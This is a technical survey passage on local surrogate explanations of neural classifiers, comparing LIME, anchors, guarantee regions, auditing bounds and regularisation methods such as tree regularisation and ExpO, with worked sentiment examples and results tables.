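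These are the precision figures before any explanation and after one:

| Task | No explanation | LIME | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% | 68.3% | 100.0% |
| Rearrest | 83.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| Questions, first image | 61.5% | 57.5% | 93.0% |
| Questions, second image | 68.4% | 76.3% | 98.9% |

On the first image, participants' predictions were slightly less accurate with a LIME explanation than with none. They made predictions for 71.5% of the questions with LIME, compared with 39.8% without an explanation and 31.9% with an anchor. Multiplying average accuracy by the average share of questions answered gives a rough estimate of the results over all questions. Participants were right on about 41% and wrong on about 30% with LIME, compared with about 30% right and 2% wrong with an anchor. Anchors are therefore the better choice if a wrong prediction is worse than no prediction.

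Anchors didn't always give participants higher precision than LIME. The two were level on the rearrest data after one explanation, and LIME was slightly ahead on the income data after two, at 89.9% compared with 87.4%. But a second LIME explanation reduced precision on the rearrest data from 98.1% to 72.9%, while precision with anchors stayed at about 96%. Participants also answered faster with anchors in every condition, and 21 of the 26 preferred them.

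Neither experiment tested an LSTM text classifier. The question-answering task comes closest, because its explanations were about words, but most of its questions were short and about a single image. There are many more chances for "not" and "bad" to occur far apart in a film review.

### A guaranteed region for the surrogate

Someone who wants to keep the linear weights can instead specify a region where they apply. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, start from a finished surrogate $g$ and count it as faithful at an input if $|f(x) - g(x)| < \epsilon$. They then look for the largest box around the explained input where $g$ is faithful at 99% or more of the points, with 99% confidence. A user can check whether a new input is inside the box by comparing each feature with its lower and upper limits. The similar search by Dhurandhar and colleagues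 returns a cube, which extends the same distance in every direction, so the most sensitive feature limits its size.

Havasi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any method for finding the largest box needs a number of model evaluations that grows like $\binom{D}{D/2}$ for $D$ features. This is 252 for ten features and about 155 million for 30. Their algorithm looks for a large box instead of the largest. It first finds an interval for each feature alone, with the others held fixed. It then merges features into larger groups and searches for each group's box only within the limits it has already found.

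To test a candidate box, the algorithm draws random points from it and rejects the box if the surrogate fails at any of them. If all $M$ points pass, we can say with confidence $1 - \rho^M$ that the surrogate is faithful on at least a share $\rho$ of the box. A single test needs 459 points to give 99% confidence that the surrogate is faithful on at least 99% of the box. Because the algorithm runs many tests, it makes each one stricter to compensate. After a failure, it records the failed points and looks for a box that avoids them.

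On breast-cancer data with 30 features, the boxes had an average volume about $10^{14.7}$ times that of boxes from a simpler method, which expands a box step by step. Because volume is the product of 30 side lengths, this makes each side only about three times as long, which is still a useful gain. On artificial data with ten features, the boxes contained 53% of the explained point's cluster, compared with 14% for the simpler method.

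Havasi and colleagues also tested whether a box can expose a misleading explanation. They took surrogates that gave one feature a weight of zero and computed boxes for a model that ignored the feature and a model that used it. The boxes were long along that feature for the first model and much shorter for the second. However, they kept only inputs where the surrogate clearly failed along the feature, so the test shows only that the method detects large omissions.

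That work used tables of numbers, but boxes on a bag of words would look a lot like anchors. Each box would require some words to be present and let the others vary, and it would guarantee that the surrogate stays close to the LSTM however those other words vary. The two-word surrogate fitted with a deletion probability of 0.01 was within 0.01 of the LSTM as long as at least one of "not" and "bad" remained. No box can represent that condition. The largest box where the guarantee holds has to require one particular word, so it contains only two of the three texts on which the surrogate is accurate.

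Guarantees based on sampling can also miss small areas where the surrogate fails. In the simplest version of Dhurandhar and colleagues' search, the chance that $Q$ random queries all miss a bad area that fills a share $F$ of the region is at most $e^{-QF}$. With 1,000 queries, this bound is about 0.005% if the bad area fills 1% of the region, but 37% if it fills 0.1%. If the surrogate fails only when a few particular words are all missing, most random samples will not reveal the failure.

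### Checking an explanation from outside

So far, the person checking the explanation could run the model on any input. A rejected loan applicant can't run the bank's model, and the bank might have a reason to give a flattering explanation. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask whether a group of such applicants could expose a false explanation by pooling their information. Each person contributes an input $x$, the model's decision, and an explanation, which consists of a region $R_x$ and a simple classifier $g_x$ that should match the model there.

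The local loss of one explanation is the share of real inputs in its region on which the two disagree:

$$L(x) = P\big(g_x(z) \ne f(z) \mid z \in R_x\big)$$

The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations have a local loss above some limit. This requires other people's inputs from the same region, and small regions contain few of them. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest share of real inputs that any region contains. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that every auditing method needs roughly $1/\lambda$ inputs to be reliable for some models and explanations. They also gave a method that needs a number proportional to $1/\lambda$, so the size of the regions determines how many inputs an audit needs.

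The lower bound is for the worst case, and some explanations will be easier to audit. But the proof uses ordinary explanations, each made up of a box and a single label, which is the form anchors take on numerical data.

Linear explanations may be accurate only in tiny regions. In one constructed example, the inputs lie on three concentric spheres of slightly different sizes, and the model labels the middle sphere differently from the other two. For any explanation of a point on the outer sphere that consists of a ball and a linear classifier, either the classifier is wrong on at least a sixth of the inputs in the ball, or the ball contains at most a fraction $3^{1-d}$ of all inputs, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. That fraction is about one in 20,000 for $d = 10$ and less than $10^{-47}$ for $d = 100$.

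LIME has an extreme version of the same problem because its region for a review consists of fragments of that review. Other customers are very unlikely to submit any of these fragments, so pooling their results would provide almost no evidence about the explanation. An auditor who can choose what to submit can get that evidence easily by deleting words and running the LSTM again. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore recommend giving auditors more access to the model. They also caution that a low local loss is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can match the model closely and still mislead in other ways.

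### Linear weights with a guarantee

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) try to combine an anchor's guarantee with a linear model's weights. They object that anchors have no limit on length, since a rule can keep growing until its precision is high enough. Their own explanations have at most $k$ non-zero weights and must match the model exactly at the explained input:

$$w \cdot x = f(x)$$

LIME doesn't require this match.

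The features are +1 or −1, and the region consists of all inputs with the same linear score as $x$. Koriche and colleagues define the relevance error as the average squared difference between the model's outputs on this region and its output at $x$, divided by four:

$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{4}\big(f(z) - f(x)\big)^2 \;\middle|\; w \cdot z = w \cdot x\right]$$

For a classifier with labels +1 and −1, the relevance error is the share of same-score inputs that get a different label. If "not" and "bad" each have a weight of 0.5 in the two-word example, only the full sentence has a score of 1, so the relevance error is zero and the weights define the same region as the anchor.

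Minimising the relevance error directly is infeasible for neural networks, because it combines a search over possible sets of features with a count over an exponential number of inputs. Koriche and colleagues instead minimise the fidelity error $F(w)$, the average of $\frac{1}{4}(w \cdot z - f(z))^2$ over all perturbations, which they can estimate by sampling. Their perturbations keep each feature unchanged with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\sigma})$, where a larger $\sigma$ means a smaller neighbourhood. All $k$ features in the explanation are therefore unchanged with probability $(1 + e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$, and whenever this happens the score is unchanged too. So the same-score inputs make up at least this share of the perturbations, and the average error on them can't exceed the total error divided by the share:

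$$R(w) \le (1 + e^{-\sigma})^k \, F(w)$$

For an explanation with five features, when $\sigma$ is 1, each feature changes with a probability of about 27% and the factor is 4.8. When $\sigma$ is 2, the probability is 12% and the factor is 1.9, and when $\sigma$ is 3, they are 5% and 1.3. The bound works in only one direction, so an explanation with a large fidelity error may still have a small relevance error. In the two-word example, the relevance error is zero, but the fidelity error is 0.125 when each word is kept half the time.

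In the experiments, LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than the new methods, which is unsurprising because LIME doesn't have to match the model at the explained input. The new methods had a lower relevance error across all the settings that were varied, but they were designed to improve relevance, so this comparison favours them.

The guarantee also covers only inputs with the same score as the original, and removing "bad" changes the score. A low relevance error therefore doesn't confirm that the weight of "bad" measures the effect of removing it. Checking that still requires the fidelity error.

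### Using a stand-in only after a check

A different approach tests whether a substitute model is good enough before using it to explain the original. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, apply this to large language models. They estimate that LIME explanations of 50 inputs, with 1,000 perturbations each, would cost over $100 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their method computes the explanation on a much cheaper language model and presents it as an explanation of the expensive one, provided two checks succeed.

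One check, run once per task, uses up to 50 inputs to compare how well explanations from the cheap model and the expensive model predict the expensive model's outputs on perturbations. The cheap model passes if a paired t-test shows, at 95% confidence, that its explanations have at least 90% of the fidelity of the expensive model's. The other check, run on every input, requires the two models to give the same answer. If they disagree, the method uses the expensive model to generate the explanation.

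For GPT-4o, the explanations had over 90% of the fidelity of the originals at 9.5% of the cost. The 9.5% appears to include no cost for running a cheap model on the user's own computer. If the user instead pays for access to the best cheap model for each task, the average is about 13% of the original cost, based on the published ratios. When the task-level check approved a cheap model, it was right 98.9% of the time on average. It rejected about a fifth of the suitable models when the explanations came from LIME, but this matters less because users can try several models.

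Passing these checks doesn't guarantee that an individual explanation is accurate. The per-task test measures an average, and the per-input test compares the models only on the original text. Two models can both label "This is not bad" positive but disagree once "not" is removed, and an explanation of "not" is based on predictions for text without it. Comparing the models on a few dozen perturbations of each input would catch many such cases and require much less computation than the 1,000 perturbations needed for a full explanation.

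## Agreement with the LSTM versus accuracy on the task

A surrogate with 95% fidelity gives the same label as the LSTM for 95% of reviews, but some of those shared labels may be wrong. The surrogate needs to repeat the LSTM's mistakes only if the goal is to understand the LSTM rather than to get a simpler classifier.

### One hundred reviews, three percentages

Suppose the LSTM labels 95 of 100 reviews correctly, and a surrogate agrees with the LSTM on 95 of the 100. The LSTM's task accuracy and the surrogate's fidelity are both 95%. The surrogate's task accuracy depends on which five reviews the two models disagree about. With only two labels, exactly one model is right on each of those five.

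| The five disagreements | Both right | Only LSTM right | Only surrogate right | Both wrong | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All where the LSTM is right | 90 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 90% |
| Four where it is right, one where it is wrong | 91 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 92% |
| All where the LSTM is wrong | 95 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 100% |

If the disagreements were independent of the LSTM's errors, the surrogate's expected accuracy would be $0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.05$, or 90.5%, close to the bottom of the range. In practice, the two models probably disagree more often on difficult reviews, where the LSTM is also more likely to be wrong, which would raise the surrogate's accuracy.

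The surrogate in the last row gives the true label for every review that the LSTM gets wrong, so it is the least useful of the three for understanding the LSTM's mistakes, even though it is the most accurate classifier.

The accuracies of two models limit how much the models can disagree. If their accuracies are $a$ and $b$ on the same two-class test, they agree on at least $a + b - 1$ of the cases and at most $1 - |a - b|$. Two accurate classifiers must therefore agree on most inputs, even if nobody fitted one to the other.

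### How much stronger is the LSTM?

For sentiment, the LSTM's advantage over a bag of words is small and sometimes negative. Maheswaranathan and colleagues reported these test accuracies for the recurrent networks they analysed and for a bag-of-words classifier:

| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |
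| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| Update-gate network | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| Plain recurrent network | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |

On Yelp, the LSTM was 1.68 points more accurate than the bag of words and made about a quarter fewer errors. On IMDB, the bag of words was more accurate than all four networks. The LSTM's lead of 0.35 points on Stanford Sentiment would amount to only about 41 sentences even if the test had used all 11,855 in the data set, so it could easily be chance.

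The IMDB result seems to reflect how well the networks were trained more than what an LSTM can do. A year later, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo reported 91.59% accuracy for an LSTM on IMDB, 4.66 points higher than the earlier result and about two points above their own bag-of-words model. Any comparison of an LSTM with a linear model is between two particular training runs.

Given these accuracies, the LSTM and the bag of words must agree on at least 88.4% of the Yelp test reviews, even though the bag of words learned only from the true labels. A surrogate that agreed with this LSTM on 90% of whole reviews would barely exceed that minimum. It therefore makes sense to report the agreement of an independently trained linear model next to the surrogate's, since only the difference is due to fitting the LSTM.

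### A bag of words that handles "not"

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo had found that words such as "not" and "extremely" briefly change how a GRU responds to the words that follow. They then built this effect into a bag of words and trained the result directly on the task. In the simplest version, the score is

$$s = b + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta_t \Big(1 + \sum_m \alpha_m e^{-k_{m,t}/\tau_m}\Big)$$

where $\beta_t$ is the weight of the word at position $t$. The inner sum covers the modifier words that came earlier in the review. Each has a learned strength $\alpha_m$ and a learned memory time $\tau_m$, and $k_{m,t}$ is the number of positions from the modifier to the current word.

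Suppose "bad" has a weight of −1, and "not" has a strength of −2 and a memory time of three words. When "bad" comes directly after "not", the factor in brackets is $1 - 2e^{-1/3}$, or about −0.43, so "bad" adds 0.43 to the score. When it comes five words after "not", the factor is about 0.62, so "bad" subtracts 0.62. The model can therefore distinguish "good, not bad" from "bad, not good", which an ordinary bag of words can't do.

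This version assumes that a modifier scales every later word in the same proportion. A stronger version gives each vocabulary word separate weights that apply only after a modifier, so a modifier can affect "stars" differently from "food". Other versions treat the beginning and end of a review as modifiers, because the GRU gave extra weight to words there. All the versions with modifier words used 400 of them.

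| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Share of the GRU's gain on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% | 0% |
| + beginning and end | 93.99% | 89.57% | 19% |
| + beginning and end, separate weights | 94.37% | 89.60% | 35% |
| + modifier words | 94.76% | 89.90% | 52% |
| + modifier words, separate weights | 95.40% | 90.68% | 81% |
| + modifier words, beginning and end, separate weights | 95.63% | 90.75% | 91% |
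| Plain recurrent network | 92.96% | 89.55% | – |
| Update-gate network | 95.67% | 89.43% | – |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% | 100% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% | – |

The last column divides each model's gain over the bag of words by the GRU's gain of 2.27 points. The largest model recovers 91% of the GRU's gain. The paper's claim of over 90% is based on this figure, which applies to one network on one data set. On Yelp, the two strongest models beat the LSTM. On IMDB, the largest model beats the GRU but recovers only about 60% of the LSTM's gain.

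The simplest modifier model is the most impressive of these because it gets over half of the GRU's gain by adding just 800 numbers, a strength and a memory time for each modifier. Separate weights add three more lists, which total 270,000 numbers with the 90,000-word Yelp vocabulary. However, the published formula multiplies all three lists by the same strength, so they would act as a single list. The largest model has about 541,000 learned numbers, each with a stated role, but that is too many for anyone to read.

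The table leaves out an obvious baseline, a bag-of-words model with word pairs such as "not bad" as extra features. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo mention that word pairs significantly improve such models, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires a memory that fades over several words.

None of these models is a surrogate for the GRU, because they learned from the true labels, not the GRU's outputs. The best model's accuracy is 95.63% and the GRU's is 95.84%, so the two could agree on anywhere from 91.5% to 99.8% of reviews. The comparison shows that the effects found in the GRU are useful for the task, but the evidence that the GRU itself relies on them comes mainly from the earlier experiment that removed them from its state.

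### A faithful surrogate that predicts badly

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured fidelity and accuracy separately for regression networks, which predict a number instead of a class. The linearity score of a network $f$ is the $R^2$ of the best linear surrogate $g$ over all the data:

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big]}{\text{Var}(f(x))}$$

A score of 1 means that a single linear model reproduces the network's outputs across all the data. For each data set, Eshbaugh trained a small feed-forward network on the true values, a linear surrogate on the network's outputs, and a linear baseline on the true values. The last three columns give each model's $R^2$ against the true values.

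| Data | Linearity score | Linear baseline | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, $y = x\sin x$ plus noise | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The artificial case is a check that the linearity score behaves sensibly. The curve $x \sin x$ is symmetric around zero, so its rising and falling parts cancel and the best straight line is flat. A local surrogate would fit much better. Near $x = 1$, for example, the curve has a slope of about 1.4, and a line with that slope would fit well over a short stretch. A low linearity score therefore doesn't rule out good local explanations.

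On the insurance data, the surrogate reproduces 92% of the variance in the network's predictions but predicts actual costs worse than the baseline does. The baseline is fitted to the actual costs by least squares, which finds the linear model with the smallest error on the data used for fitting, so a linear surrogate fitted to the network's predictions can at best match it on that data. Eshbaugh refers to several cases in which a high-fidelity surrogate does worse than a linear baseline, but the reported figures include only this one.

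The size of the gap is more surprising. If both linear models are exact fits on the same data, the surrogate's extra error equals the part of the network's error that a linear model could predict. Here the extra error is $0.78 - 0.67 = 0.11$ of the variance, and the network's total error is 0.13. Adding a linear correction to the network would then raise its $R^2$ from 0.87 to 0.98. A well-trained network shouldn't have so much error that a linear model could remove. These relations hold only approximately on new data, but the gap may reflect this network or this test split more than surrogates in general.

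Another experiment used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the network on districts in the middle 80% of incomes, then tested it there and on the poorest and richest tenths. The errors are root mean square errors, so lower is better.

| Districts | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Poorest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
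| Richest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity is nearly the same in the middle and richest groups, but the surrogate is much less accurate than the network in the middle group and more accurate in the richest. The network's predictions get much worse in rich districts it never trained on, and the linear surrogate happens to extrapolate better there. A user could not detect this change from the fidelity figure.

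Eshbaugh correctly concludes that a surrogate can explain what a network does and still miss what makes it accurate. This matters most to people who read a surrogate's weights as facts about the world. Someone who wants to know what drives insurance costs should look at the baseline or at the network's non-linear part. But the surrogate's low accuracy doesn't make it a worse explanation of the network. A customer asking why the network quoted a high price needs the model that matches the network.

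The experiments used global surrogates of feed-forward networks, so they don't measure how often the problem arises for local surrogates of an LSTM.

### Using the linear model only where it is good enough

If a linear model is almost as accurate as the LSTM on most reviews, it could classify the easy ones itself and leave the rest to the LSTM. Rafique, Wang and Lin (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors*, describe a way to do this with any classifier. Each class $k$ gets its own list of weights $w_k$ and a margin $\theta_k \ge 0$. The combined model's label for an input $x$ is

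$$f(x) = \begin{cases} k & \text{if } w_k \cdot x - w_j \cdot x \ge \theta_k \text{ for every other class } j \\ f_b(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f_b$ is the original classifier. Suppose the linear scores for a review are 2.1 for positive, 0.8 for neutral and 0.3 for negative, and the margin for positive is 1. Positive leads by 1.3, so the linear model labels the review. If the positive score were 1.4, the lead would be only 0.6 and the original classifier would decide.

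Training chooses the weights and margins together by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(w, \theta) + C_1 \sum_k \theta_k + C_2\, r(w)$$

If the original classifier labels a training example correctly, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ only penalises the linear part for a confident wrong label, but if the classifier is wrong, the linear part has to give the right label by the full margin. A larger $C_1$ shrinks the margins, so the linear model handles a larger share of the examples, a share the paper calls transparency. The term $r(w)$ keeps the number of non-zero weights small. The problem is convex, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

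The method needs only the original classifier's labels for the training examples, but a flexible classifier can be nearly perfect on examples it trained on. It would then make too few errors for the fitting procedure to learn from, so the procedure would assign it too many inputs.

Rafique and colleagues varied $C_1$ and plotted accuracy against the share of cases handled by the linear model, using random forests, boosted trees and neural networks as the original classifiers. On thyroid diagnoses, accuracy fell almost in a straight line as the linear share grew. It also fell steadily for forest types and drivers' responses to coupons. On a survey of childhood illness in India, accuracy stayed level at first, then dropped sharply. One combined model for the survey handled 77.7% of cases linearly and was 66.4% accurate, compared with 66.0% for the random forest alone. It used 26 non-zero weights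 across five classes, while decision trees with 46 to 84 rules reached only 62% to 63% accuracy.

*Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) reports similarly varied results for a two-class version, which uses one linear score and two thresholds. Cases that score between the thresholds go to the original classifier, and the linear model handles the rest. On census data about income, accuracy barely changed until the linear model handled about half the cases. On a survey of young people exposed to violence, accuracy rose slightly until the linear model handled 80% of cases, then fell quickly. On two other data sets, accuracy fell with every increase in the linear model's share of cases.

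Rafique and colleagues recommend picking the point just before accuracy drops, but *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) warns that a curve drawn on the tuning data will look too good, and therefore measures the final models on separate test data. On an employment data set, three methods that use short rules instead of linear models reached 72.8% accuracy with a share of 64.3%, 73.7% with 75.8%, and 74.0% with 70.1%. The first is worse than the other two on both measures, so the choice of method can matter as much as the position on the curve. The 0.4-point gain on the illness survey is small enough that selection or chance could account for it.

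Rafique and colleagues didn't test a recurrent network, but Yelp sentiment looks like a good task for trying their method on one. Replacing the LSTM completely with a bag of words would lower accuracy by 1.68 points, so replacing it only on the clearest reviews should lower it less. The linear model would handle reviews full of praise, and the LSTM would handle most of those with mixed or negated words. However, a linear model could give a wrong answer with high confidence on a review such as "not bad, not boring, not slow".

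When the linear model labels a review, its weights explain the prediction exactly. They explain the combined system but not the LSTM, which might have given the review a different label, or the same label for different reasons. The hard reviews are left to the LSTM, and explaining its predictions for them still requires a local surrogate.

### Training a network to be simple in each region

Another option is to train the network so that a simple surrogate will fit it. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) did this for GRUs in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, using small decision trees as the surrogates. They penalize the average path length, which is the average number of tests an input passes through in a tree fitted to the network's labels.

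Gradient descent can't use the path length directly, because small changes to the network's weights make the tree change in jumps. The researchers therefore trained a second, small network to estimate it from the first network's weights, and used the gradient of that estimate.

They tested the method on sequences of hospital measurements, HIV treatment records and speech. On these tasks, the trees agreed with the GRUs on 81% to 93% of test cases. When the trees' paths averaged 20 to 30 tests, which is still hard to follow by hand, the penalised GRUs were clearly more accurate on the sepsis and speech tasks than GRUs with ordinary penalties on their weights. On the speech data, the penalty nearly doubled the time per training pass, from 2,116 to 3,977 seconds, but updating the estimate less often removed most of the extra time.

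A single small tree may be too crude for every input. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore let experts divide the inputs into regions $X_1, \dots, X_R$, such as patients at different levels of risk, and fit a tree in each. Training minimises

$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}(y_n, f(x_n)) + \lambda \max_{r} \text{APL}(X_r, f)$$

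where APL is the average path length and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Using the maximum means that only the most complex region pays. When the researchers penalised the sum instead, the network sometimes gave every input in an easy region the same label and left a harder region complicated. The maximum had its own drawback, since two regions could take turns being the most complex, and training took about nine times as long. Their final version spreads the penalty over the few most complex regions.

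In an artificial test with 250 noisy training points, the true boundary consisted of five rectangles at different heights:

| Penalty | Accuracy | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| Ordinary penalty on weights | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| One tree for all inputs | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Regional, sum | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Regional, maximum | 92.9% | 8.1 |
| Regional, few most complex | 93.1% | 8.2 |

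The regional penalty raised accuracy by ten points here because the unpenalised network had fitted the noise. It also did well on four standard data sets where the unpenalised network overfitted. Overfitting of this kind favours the penalty. With plenty of clean data, a penalty has less overfitting to prevent and more useful detail to remove. A strong enough penalty would reduce every tree to zero tests and bring accuracy close to chance.

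The regional trees agreed with their networks on 88% to 91% of cases. Wu and colleagues consider perfect agreement undesirable because the network should be free to depart from the tree on difficult inputs, and they note that pushing fidelity close to 1 reduces accuracy. This compromise is sensible for prediction but awkward for explanation, since the tree then fails to match the network on the cases where a doctor might most want to know the network's reasons. With 89% fidelity on a two-class task, the tree's accuracy could also be up to 11 percentage points below the network's.

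### Training for a good local linear fit

A small tree doesn't make a good target for LIME, because its output jumps from one value to another. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, instead penalise a network for being hard to approximate with local linear models. For each training input, their method ExpO draws $m$ nearby points, runs the network on them, fits a linear model to the outputs by least squares, and adds the remaining error to the training loss:

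$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathcal{L}(f, x_i, y_i) + \gamma\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f(x'_{ij}) - \beta_i \cdot x'_{ij}\big)^2\right]$$

Here $x'_{ij}$ are the points near $x_i$, $\beta_i$ holds the fitted weights, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The whole expression is differentiable, so it needs no second network. If there are too few nearby points, a linear model fits any network perfectly and the penalty is zero, as with the single-word deletions described earlier. A version that takes less computation changes one randomly chosen feature at a time.

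The table compares ordinary networks with ExpO networks on six regression data sets. "Misfit" is the average squared difference between the predictions of the network and those of LIME's linear model near a test input. A seventh data set was already almost linear.

| Data set | Task error, ordinary | Task error, ExpO | Misfit, ordinary | Misfit, ExpO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel use | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.041 | 0.011 |
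| Communities | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.110 | 0.079 |
| Housing | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.057 |
| Music | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.112 | 0.066 |
| Red wine | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.033 | 0.0025 |
| Song release year | 0.583 | 0.557 | 0.117 | 0.029 |

ExpO reduced the misfit between LIME's linear model and the network on every data set, while the network's error on the task hardly changed. On the housing data, this misfit was originally as large as the network's error in predicting the true prices, and ExpO cut it by more than half.

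Plumb and colleagues also asked people to raise a predicted house price to a target by changing one feature at a time, guided by the explanations. The 54 participants kept in the analysis needed an average of 8.0 changes with the ExpO network and 11.5 with the ordinary one. The ExpO explanations were more useful to 28 of them, while 11 preferred the ordinary network's explanations and 15 had no preference. The task provides better evidence than the misfit alone because participants had to predict how the network would respond to a change.

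These results come from models trained on tables of numbers, where a smoother function often predicts just as well. For an LSTM on text, the obvious version would create nearby points by deleting words from the sentence, and it would penalise the interactions that let the LSTM handle "not bad". In the two-word example, if the other three outputs stayed the same, a perfect linear fit would require the output for "This is not bad" to fall from 0.9 to −0.1, which isn't a valid probability. A strong penalty would push the LSTM back towards a bag of words, though a weak one would leave some of the interaction.
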